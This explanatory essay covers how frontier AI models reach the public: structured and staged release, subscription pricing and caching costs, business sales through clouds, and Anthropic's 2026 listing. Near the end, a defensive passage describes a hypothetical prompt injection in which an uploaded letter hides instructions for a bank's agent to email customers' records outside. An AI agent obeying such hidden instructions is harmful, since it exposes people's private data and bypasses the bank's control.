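# How the most capable AI systems are likely to reach the public

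## What counts as reaching the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most frontier models in 2026 are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Deciding to build such a model is separate from deciding how to let people use it. The developer can put the model into an app, sell it to businesses, limit it to a short list of approved organisations, publish it as a file, or keep it internal and release only its results.

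Anthropic took two such decisions within nine weeks in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had no plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. On 9 June it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was putting Fable 5, a model of the same class, on sale to anyone. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. A vetted group got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of those blocks lifted. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*,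 Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that an Anthropic product head attributed the timing to growing confidence in the safeguards, and that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. Three days after the launch, a US government export control directive led Anthropic to suspend both models.

There are reasons to say that Anthropic's strongest model reached the public in April, that it did so in June, or that it hasn't yet. Choosing between these answers requires defining some terms.

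A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Almost everyone else reaches a frontier model over a network. Programmers use an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Individuals mostly use a packaged consumer product, an app or subscription that a person can buy and use without technical work or an employer's contract. General availability means that any paying customer in a served country can use the model without individual approval.

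Models often become generally available and appear in a consumer product at the same time, but not always. A model can be on open sale while most people still need a programmer's help or an extra payment to use it. Amazon's cloud business offered Fable 5 to all its customers on launch day (AWS, 2026), but those customers are mainly developers and companies. Anthropic's own API also offered the model in full from the first day. Anthropic included it in Claude app subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge for it separately after that, because it was unsure of having enough computing capacity.

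### Three senses of "reach"

In the plainest sense, an AI system reaches the public when people use it themselves and choose what to ask it. In a looser sense, it reaches them when an organisation uses it to serve them, as when a bank runs its help desk on a frontier model. In the loosest sense, people receive only what the system produced, such as a drug or a software fix, and can benefit from it even when no model is running.

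The Firefox web browser shows how much the answers can differ. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that its team had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. (The two scans were not a controlled comparison, and a later account by Mozilla's engineers, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), gave other AI models part of the credit for their bug-hunting.) Someone outside the partner organisations who updated the browser that week could not use Mythos Preview on any terms. Nor was anyone running it on her behalf when she opened a web page, since Mozilla's engineers had used it to check the browser's code, not to handle her requests. But her computer now had the 271 fixes. The model had not reached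 her in the first sense, had reached her in the second only if we stretch the word "serving", and had clearly reached her in the third.

After the June release she could buy Fable 5, but when its classifiers detected a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Only vetted users could still use the skill that had found the Firefox bugs.

Reach is hardest to observe when an organisation uses a model to serve people, because the model may pass through several firms on the way. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes a typical chain in which a partner firm builds a translation service on a general-purpose model and another company bundles that service into a cloud product. The end user may not know which model is involved and has no say in the choice. Counting app users therefore misses people whom a model affects every day.

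People can also have permission to use a model without being able to run it. In his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed model may stay out of reach for most people because the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. A university with a server room can use a free download directly, but most households can use the model only if somebody else hosts it.

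Which sense matters depends on what is at stake. Someone who cares about secure browsers may be satisfied with the repairs. But people who receive only results cannot use the system on their own problems, and only direct use really addresses the worry that a few companies and their partners will have abilities that others lack.

### Four questions that tell the routes apart

Whether a model has reached the public depends on who may use it and under what conditions, which of its capabilities the developer has switched off, and whose computers it runs on.

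The answers to the last two questions were the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short fragment of text). Anthropic had to keep a record of all traffic to both for 30 days, and both ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. They differed in who could use them and in what the classifiers blocked.

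A model may have capabilities that its users can use only under certain conditions. The partners who received Mythos Preview in April had a model able to do nearly anything a language model could then do, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the terms of access restricted them to cybersecurity work. A developer can enforce a rule about purpose only after noticing a breach, whereas a classifier acts on the request itself, whoever sends it. Vetted users may still face some blocks. Anthropic's planned programme for biologists would lift those on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking.

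Much of this thinking comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which Toby Shevlane wrote while at the University of Oxford. It starts from the observation that a trained model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled, arm's-length use structured access. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, either within the software or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building another, to escape the use controls.

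Shevlane argues that developers cannot simply publish the safe parts and withhold the dangerous ones, because know-how does not divide that way. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not use the model at all unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it. He adds that a developer cannot take published information back if the harm turns out worse than expected, and that the first recipients can pass it on. If the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can watch how people use it, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability later. The question of whose computers run the model therefore differs in kind from the other three, because a developer can revise its answers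 to those at any time but cannot undo publication.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, supplied the map that later writers tend to start from. Irene Solaiman, of the AI company Hugging Face, arranged releases along a line with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access;
- gradual or staged release, over a period the developer sets;
- hosted access, through a simple interface on the developer's servers;
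- cloud-based or API access, which lets outsiders build on the model and study it more closely;
- downloadable, where users get the model itself but perhaps not its training data;
- fully open, where they get every component.

At each level of access (hosted, API or downloadable), developers also choose between gated access for selected people and access for the public. More open access makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Gating works poorly for downloadable models. The image model Stable Diffusion was meant to move from hosted access to published weights in an orderly way, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

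The gradient is a good guide to what developers release, but a poorer guide to what other people receive. One of its levels, staged release, is a timetable, and a model released this way may end up at any other level. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both be at the API access level, with restrictions on who can use one of them, and the gradient would not show that they can do different things. It also has no separate level for a fully closed model that repairs a browser.

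Both writers recognized that controlling access gives power. Solaiman warned that closed release concentrates influence in a few rich companies. Shevlane acknowledged the danger but replied that governments could regulate access, or other bodies could make the decisions instead of developers. Toh and Jain (2026) build on that idea in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They separate the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may have a given capability. They propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body manage access, with broad access to modest systems and recorded, accountable access to frontier systems. No such regime exists. In practice, the developer still answers most of the four questions, and governments intervene at some points.

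### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The distinctions grew mostly out of OpenAI's practice. On 14 February 2019 the company presented GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*. Citing the risk of malicious use, it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. By May it was calling the approach a "staged release". According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and a later one about a quarter, while selected research institutions studied the full model. Solaiman counts four sizes released over nine months.

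The last and largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI published it although larger language models had come out since August, and said it was keeping to the plan so that others would have a complete test case. This suggests that one developer's caution can hold back little when others are close behind. Reactions during the year were mixed. In its six-month review, OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face had chosen not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the academic team behind GROVER, a similar model, had kept its own large versions back. A developer named Adam King put up a website where people could try whatever OpenAI had already published. People who could not run a model from a file needed a site like his to use GPT-2.

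When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved users send requests to its servers. Users needed separate approval to build an application on the model. Shevlane treats this as an early case of structured access and notes that the motive was partly commercial and partly fear of mass-produced disinformation. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat window that ran on its servers and required no programming. Solaiman observes that its ease of use let a far wider range of people try such a model but also raised concern about misuse.

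The public thus went from receiving a file to using a service, and the way developers staged releases changed too. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from weaker models to stronger ones. In 2026 Anthropic instead staged its release by user and by safeguard, starting with a vetted group and selling to everyone once it trusted its classifiers.

### The argument for releasing step by step

OpenAI gave its reasons for this kind of gradualism in a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that powerful AI will speed up change in the world, and that people and institutions need time to adapt. To do so they need experience of real systems, because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong and planning without it is very difficult. OpenAI added that mistakes do less harm while the systems are weak. On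 this reasoning, a developer should release a series of increasingly capable models, so that society never has only one chance to get everything right.

OpenAI's argument for continuous deployment may be sound and still not apply to every release. It depends on capability rising in small steps. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview a larger jump than most earlier releases, and a developer with such a model has no smaller step to release next. OpenAI also says little about the form of release, although its emphasis on people "personally" experiencing the benefits and downsides suggests direct use, which neither a software repair nor a partner programme provides. The argument also depends on the developer being able to learn from a release and correct course, which is possible with a hosted model but not with published weights. OpenAI had a product to sell when it wrote this, though that does not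 make the reasoning wrong. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were empowering malicious actors.

The table gives the usual answers to the four questions for each route. Government approval has no row because it is a condition that can apply to several routes.

| Route | Who may use it | What the developer switches off | Conditions | Whose computers |
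|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app or subscription | Anyone in a served country who signs up | Whatever it blocks for the general public | Terms of use, usage limits, often a fee | The developer's or a cloud provider's |
| Sale to businesses and developers | Any paying customer, who may pass the service on to others | Usually the same as for the general public | Contract, price by volume, data retention | The developer's or a cloud provider's |
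| Governments, schools and hospitals | Staff, and sometimes the people they serve | The public blocks; the institution may add its own | Purchasing contract and the institution's rules | The developer's, a cloud provider's or the institution's |
| Vetted users only | People or organisations with approval, one by one or by category | Little or nothing in the approved field | Approval, a stated purpose, monitoring | The developer's or a cloud provider's |
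| Two-version release | Everyone for one version, vetted users for the other | Dangerous fields for everyone, fewer for vetted users | Payment for both, approval for the second | The developer's or a cloud provider's |
| Internal use, results released | The developer's own staff | Possibly nothing | Company rules; outsiders get results on the developer's terms | The developer's own or rented machines |
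| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the model | Nothing that a skilled user cannot switch back on | A licence, which is hard to enforce | The user's own or rented machines |

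## Consumer apps and subscriptions

ChatGPT, the Claude app and Google's Gemini app are packaged consumer products. A ChatGPT account that a company buys for an employee is not a consumer product, because the employee loses it when they leave the company.

A strong model that is available in a consumer app but costs extra is a harder case. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is an example for subscribers to Pro, the basic paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers can pick Fable from the same menu as the other models, on the web, a phone or a desktop computer, but their plan's usage allowance doesn't cover it. They pay with usage credits, a balance that runs down as the model works.

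Fable 5.2 still fits the definition, which depends on who can buy the product and what skill they need, not on how the seller charges for it. Someone who has never written code can buy credits and give Fable a task. The Decoder reported when this arrangement began that Pro users would pay API prices, which would make the app no cheaper for them than the API. Anthropic offers Fable to every paying Claude subscriber but includes it in the subscription fee only on the more expensive plans.

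### The commercial argument

The case for expecting the strongest models in consumer apps has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mass audience brings in revenue and forms habits that keep people with a product.
2. If one company doesn't serve that audience with its best model, a rival will.
3. The cost of serving a model falls, so a model that is too expensive for most people today won't stay that way for long.
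4. Companies that build frontier models will therefore offer them to consumers, at release or soon after.

OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and that more than 100 million of them, or about 8%, were paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In February, CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026) reported 50 million subscribers. OpenAI also had over 9 million paying business users that month, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Together the two groups made up between 6% and 7% of weekly users. The paying share has grown since then, but the December total includes accounts that businesses pay for, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from households.

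Some of those people also pay very little. OpenAI's Plus plan costs $20 a month, while its Go plan costs $8 in the United States and around $5 in countries such as India. The Information reported that at the start of 2026 OpenAI expected Go to reach 112 million subscribers within the year, and Plus to shrink by 80% to about 9 million. The December total suggests that Go fell short of that forecast. Even so, OpenAI was planning for tens of millions of people to move to a cheaper plan, and hoped to earn more from showing them ads than it lost in fees.

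In February, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, shown only to users on the free and Go tiers. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The latest figure is $3 billion a year, but finance chief Sarah Friar got it by annualizing a single day's ad sales, from Cyber Monday in late November, and warned that it would take a while to become a steady rate, according to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Even at that rate, ads would bring in only about $2.50 a year per weekly user.

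Habit is harder to measure. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes students using ChatGPT to work through homework and parents using it to plan trips and budgets. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, has claimed that OpenAI also learns faster as more people use it. Both may be right, but most of those people formed the habit using a model weaker than OpenAI's best. Companies can also make money by selling to businesses rather than building a big audience. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it had about 40 million customers. It took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, mostly from businesses, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

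A better model does not always raise spending. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a surge in OpenAI's sales after GPT-6 came out in September. GPT-6.2 followed in November to a mixed reception, and revenue stayed at a yearly rate of about $50 billion. Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected. The revenue figures are a good reason for a developer to run a consumer app, but a much weaker reason to offer its strongest model to every user.

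### What a flat fee has to cover

The main obstacle to offering the most capable models by subscription is that the subscriber pays the same price every month, while the provider's cost rises with every token the model reads or writes. An extra hour of use takes up expensive chips that another customer could have used, whereas a film service spends almost nothing when a subscriber watches one more film.

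Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting price for its counterpart for vetted users. Suppose a subscriber asks the model to go through a large set of documents and write a report, and that it reads 1 million tokens and writes 50,000. The reading costs $8 and the writing costs $2 (0.05 × $40), for a total of $10. Two such tasks cost as much as a $20 subscription, and one a day for a month would cost $300 at these prices.

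Flat fees can still work if most subscribers use little. If nine subscribers in ten never ran such a task, the tenth could run 20 a month before using up the group's fees. But a model that can work for days attracts people who want days of work from it. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that do parts of the job. OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, are always on and act without waiting for a prompt, so usage no longer depends on how often a subscriber picks up her phone. Each dot has its own remote computer for tasks on the web, and OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers in December.

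Anthropic charges $10, but its own cost is lower. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure came to 55% of Anthropic's revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that ratio, the task in the example would cost Anthropic $5.50. Even that is probably too high, because the 55% covers training new models as well as running existing ones for customers. However, the 55% is a company-wide average that includes subscribers who pay far less than list price for what they use, so the true figure for Fable could be quite different.

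Caching changes the cost more. An agent on a long job resends much of the same text to the model at every step: its instructions, the files it is working on, and the record of what it has done. With caching, the provider keeps the processed form of that text instead of processing it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Suppose 900,000 of the million input tokens in the example are repeats.

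| Part of the task | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 repeated input tokens | $7.20 | $0.18 |
| 100,000 new input tokens | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $10.00 | $2.98 |

A $20 fee now covers six tasks, excluding any initial charge for storing the text, and most of the cost is for what the model writes. The saving depends on the job, and a million tokens of documents that the model reads only once would still cost $8.

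However, when a provider is short of chips, each task it runs for a subscriber may displace one that an API customer would have paid for in full. The provider then gives up close to the list price, however little the electricity and hardware cost. Anthropic was short of capacity in the summer of 2026, which makes its treatment of subscribers easier to understand.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI ration their best models

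Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks in June, but the government's export controls cut that period short. When the model returned on 1 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits to use it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July just hours before it expired. Anthropic later extended it again, to 19 July.

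From 20 July, Anthropic permanently included Fable 5 in its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and in premium Team seats. Subscribers could still use it for up to half of their weekly limits. The Decoder noted that the general limits shrank by a third at the same time, which reduced the Fable 5 allowance too. Pro subscribers received a one-time $100 credit and then paid by use. At Fable 5's price, the credit would have covered eight tasks like the one in the example, without caching.

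Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks AI releases on his blog, had little doubt that Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its subscription plans because of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he judged to be in the same class. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also thought competition the likely reason and put Sol's cost at a third of Fable's. Anthropic's own explanation was about demand, which it admitted had been hard to manage. The two accounts are compatible: Anthropic wanted to take Fable out of the plans because it was short of chips, but couldn't because of competition from Sol.

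This is the best evidence for the premise about rivals, though their influence was limited. Within weeks of Sol's arrival, competition had secured Fable's place in the $100 plan, but not in Pro. Five months later the terms are much the same. Max and Ultra subscribers can use Fable 5.2 for up to half of their weekly limits, which it uses up faster than other Claude models do, while Pro subscribers buy credits to use it.

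OpenAI was more generous with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that the company began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work, and promised the model to Plus and Pro subscribers within days. OpenAI delayed the consumer release partly for safety, and the consumer version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. A spokesperson also told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that Astra was "a very large model" and that a limited start would let the company add computing capacity.

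A subscriber to the $20 Plus plan could therefore use OpenAI's flagship without paying more, but OpenAI limited how much. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, eWeek's *OpenAI Courts ‘Vibe Coders’ With New $100 ChatGPT Plan* reported that the $100 plan allowed five times as much use as Plus and the $200 plan 20 times as much, and that both included a Pro model that Plus subscribers didn't get. OpenAI can also change the limits without changing the price. After Astra's release, it found that it had been undercounting subscribers' use. Once it corrected the mistake, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster for the same fee.

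### What people get without paying

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, and the launch plans for Astra did not include them. In August OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default on the free tier and on Go. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that free users could exchange unlimited text messages with Luna and would get a "Think" button that makes it spend longer on a hard question. Anthropic's free plan doesn't offer Fable, even for credits.

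For everyday questions, free users may not be missing much. In OpenAI's internal tests, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, and Sol, which subscribers had, made roughly 68% fewer. The gap probably matters more for long jobs inside other software, which OpenAI built Astra to do. Those jobs also cost more to run. Advertising revenue of $2.50 per user per year would cover a quarter of the $10 task, or most of it with caching.

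In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion a year from advertising by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It had earlier projected 2.6 billion weekly users for 2030, as Business Standard's *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030* (2025) reported. If both forecasts came true, advertising would bring in about $38 a year per weekly user, enough to pay for nearly four of the $10 tasks at today's list price. Free access to the strongest models on a large scale would require much cheaper computing as well as more advertisements.

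Companies with other sources of income might be willing to lose money on a consumer assistant. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July and the advantage of a link to the company's search engine, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Meta, which makes the Muse models, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it can offer an assistant in apps people already use, with no new download or subscription. It also has a large advertising business, so an assistant that keeps people in those apps could be worth its cost even if the assistant itself showed no ads. Owning the apps makes it cheaper for Meta to find users, but each hour of a frontier model's use still takes as many chips as it would at any other company. Meta therefore has the same reason as OpenAI to give its free users a smaller model.

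A large free audience also brings legal duties. At the end of August the European Union placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules of its Digital Services Act, which apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had four months to comply with these rules, which cover areas including illegal content and the service's effects on minors and on users' mental health. A developer that sells only to companies has far fewer of these duties.

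### When consumers will be able to afford it

Only the third premise, falling cost, could remove the obstacle. Anthropic's prices for Mythos-class models provide a short record of this decline. The last column of the table shows what the example task would cost at each price without caching.

| 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
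| April | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $31.25 |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | $12.50 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $12.50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10.00 |

The price fell by 68% in about seven months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut the charge for repeat readings by 75% in September, when the base price appears not to have changed. For a long-running agent, that could save more than the later cut in the base price.

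How soon a $20 plan could include such a model depends on how fast prices fall. For a subscriber who runs one task a day, with caching, the model costs about $89 a month at today's prices, so prices would have to fall by a factor of about four and a half before the fee covered it. If they kept falling as fast as they did between April and November, that would happen in the summer of 2027. If they fell only as fast as they have since June, by a fifth every five months, it would take until the autumn of 2029.

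The later date is the safer guess. Anthropic set the April price for a few dozen vetted partners and the June price for the open market, so the first and largest drop may be due more to the change in customers than to lower costs. These are also one company's list prices over less than a year. Anthropic could include the model in subscriptions sooner, since a task costs it less than it charges and many subscribers would run fewer than one a day. But people may well ask for longer tasks as the models get better at them.

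However, that estimate is for the newest and largest model, which consumers may not need. By July Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its successor, Opus 5.5, beats September's Fable 5.1 on nearly every test that Anthropic lists, from software engineering to using a computer, and Anthropic recommends it over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work. Abilities that cost $125 per million output tokens in April are therefore reaching cheaper models within months, except for the skills that Anthropic blocks for the general public. A person with a $20 plan will probably get those abilities in a smaller model, while the newest Fable still costs extra.

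## Sale to businesses and developers

Companies can afford the newest models far more easily than a person on a $20 plan. A company's programmers can call a model through an API, or the company can order it through a cloud provider it already uses or buy workplace software with the model built in. People then use the model as employees or customers of those companies.

Suppose a woman asks in her bank's app whether she can pause her loan repayments for two months. The bank's software sends her question to a frontier model, along with her loan record and the bank's rules on payment breaks, and the model drafts a reply. An employee may check the draft, or the app may show it to her immediately. She didn't choose the model and may not know the bank uses one. She also can't use it for anything else, because the bank decides which topics it covers, so it reaches her only in the looser sense.

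Cognition was adding GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to its coding agent, Devin, on launch day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. A bank whose programmers use Devin can therefore end up using the model without having chosen it.

### Why developers want business customers

A business pays for every token it uses, unlike a subscriber, who can run a model all day at the developer's expense. Microsoft sells GPT-6 Astra through its Azure cloud at the same standard rate as OpenAI, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a customer's loan question, the customer's record and the bank's rules come to 5,000 tokens and the reply to 500, the answer costs 7.5 cents. If 4,000 of those tokens are rules that the bank sends every time, caching them lowers the cost to about 4 cents. A bank with a million such questions a month would pay about $39,000 with caching or $75,000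 without it. It will compare that with the cost of staff time, whereas a household compares a subscription with its other monthly bills.

Businesses also pay for things that few households want. Microsoft charges 10% more for a deployment in its US data zone, and at least 50% more for requests with very long inputs.

But paying by use also gives the bank a reason not to buy the strongest model, because most loan questions are easy and a smaller model could answer them for much less. The bank can keep the frontier model for hard cases or for its programmers, and its customers probably wouldn't notice. So a company can buy a lot of frontier AI while its own customers get a weaker model.

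The developer also knows more about a business than about an individual. A company signs a contract, and the developer can trace misuse to an account and close it. This protection is limited, because attackers can use a customer's account with stolen passwords or access keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported that some of the misuse the company had found involved stolen credentials, and that it could hardly detect such cases without monitoring the traffic.

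### What Anthropic's prospectus showed

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and published its prospectus on 26 October. Its shares sold for $83 each and began trading on 19 November. The sale was the largest initial public offering in history, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

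The prospectus gave outsiders their first full look at Anthropic's finances. The revenue figures in the table are from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). The cloud shares are from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

| Period | Revenue | Share sold through cloud providers |
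|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% |

In 2025 Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions. This split doesn't separate businesses from households, because companies buy subscriptions for their staff and individual programmers can pay by use. Customer size is a better guide. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* reports that more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year supplied $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of revenue. Hardly any household spends that much, and smaller companies are also customers, so organisations must account for at least about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue. Before the public filing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's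 *How Anthropic makes money* estimated the business share at roughly 80%.

Each of those large customers paid about $1 million on average in six months, as much as 8,400 people on a $20 plan. But their spending varied widely. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that the five largest customers, which Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. People who have a Claude Enterprise account but don't write code with it cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). An employer would need more than 110 of them to be a $100,000 customer. Most of the money therefore probably comes from programmers and from software that calls the model automatically, and much less from office workers' questions.

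Some of these figures are more reliable than others. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not of figures for part of a year. The "run-rate" that AI companies often quote is less reliable still. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run-rate by adding 13 times the last 28 days of use-based sales to 12 times a month of subscriptions, so an unusually busy four weeks inflates the total.

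Less information is available about OpenAI. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to seek a stock market listing, so figures for OpenAI come from its own statements and press reports. OpenAI's count of more than 9 million paying business users in February is unaudited and does not measure revenue.

After a listing, outside shareholders who want growth couldn't force Anthropic to sell its strongest models sooner or more widely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, controlled by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects alongside its shareholders' interests. If commercial pressure changes how Anthropic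 releases its models, that pressure is more likely to come from customers and the company's own spending plans than from shareholders.

### Selling through other companies' clouds

When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. This suits large buyers because adding a new supplier that will hold sensitive data means changing contracts and notifying their own customers. Anthropic also gets the use of three sales forces much bigger than its own.

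Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the cloud platforms about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 16 cents on the dollar. The rate may have gone up since. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when cloud sales came to about $7.8 billion. If all of that increase went to the cloud platforms, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, but the partners include others, so the true rate is probably lower.

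OpenAI has complained that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue and the platforms' cut as a marketing cost, which makes its business look billions of dollars bigger. Anthropic replied, according to Reuters, that it follows established accounting practice because it sets the prices and provides the service. Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI under either method. If 48% of its third-quarter sales went through cloud platforms and the platforms kept 35% of that money, subtracting their fees would reduce Anthropic's revenue from $17 billion to about $14 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

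The bigger risk is that the cloud companies sell competing models. Google sells Gemini and can see what Anthropic charges. Hindustan Times noted that Anthropic's prospectus described the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warned that they could favour their own AI. A bank that takes whatever its cloud provider recommends could then end up with a model other than Anthropic's, and the bank's customers would have no say in that choice either.

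### What an administrator can control

GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary software by reading the screen and clicking, as an employee does. For a company this is more useful than a chatbot and also riskier, because the model can delete a record or send a file to the wrong person. OpenAI's controls for business customers work in steps:

1. At launch Astra was off in enterprise workspaces, and an administrator had to turn it on.
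2. The administrator can restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications, and can set rules for uploads, downloads and browsing history.
3. A confirmation policy can make Astra stop and ask a person before it does anything consequential.
4. An automated reviewer checks actions that might be unsafe or that nobody authorised.

The bank could give Astra access only to its loan system. Astra could then look up the customer's record and draft a reply, but an employee would have to approve any change to her repayments. Limiting Astra's access also protects the bank against tricks. Microsoft warns that content on an agent's screen may be meant to mislead it. A customer could upload a letter with hidden instructions to email other people's records to an outside address. Without access to email, Astra couldn't send the records even if it tried to follow the instructions.

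Microsoft adds controls of its own, including sign-in through its identity system, access rights based on a person's role, and a record of the agent's actions. It tells customers that these controls don't remove the risk and that choosing the right settings is up to them. A careless administrator can approve every application, and an employee who has to confirm hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them.

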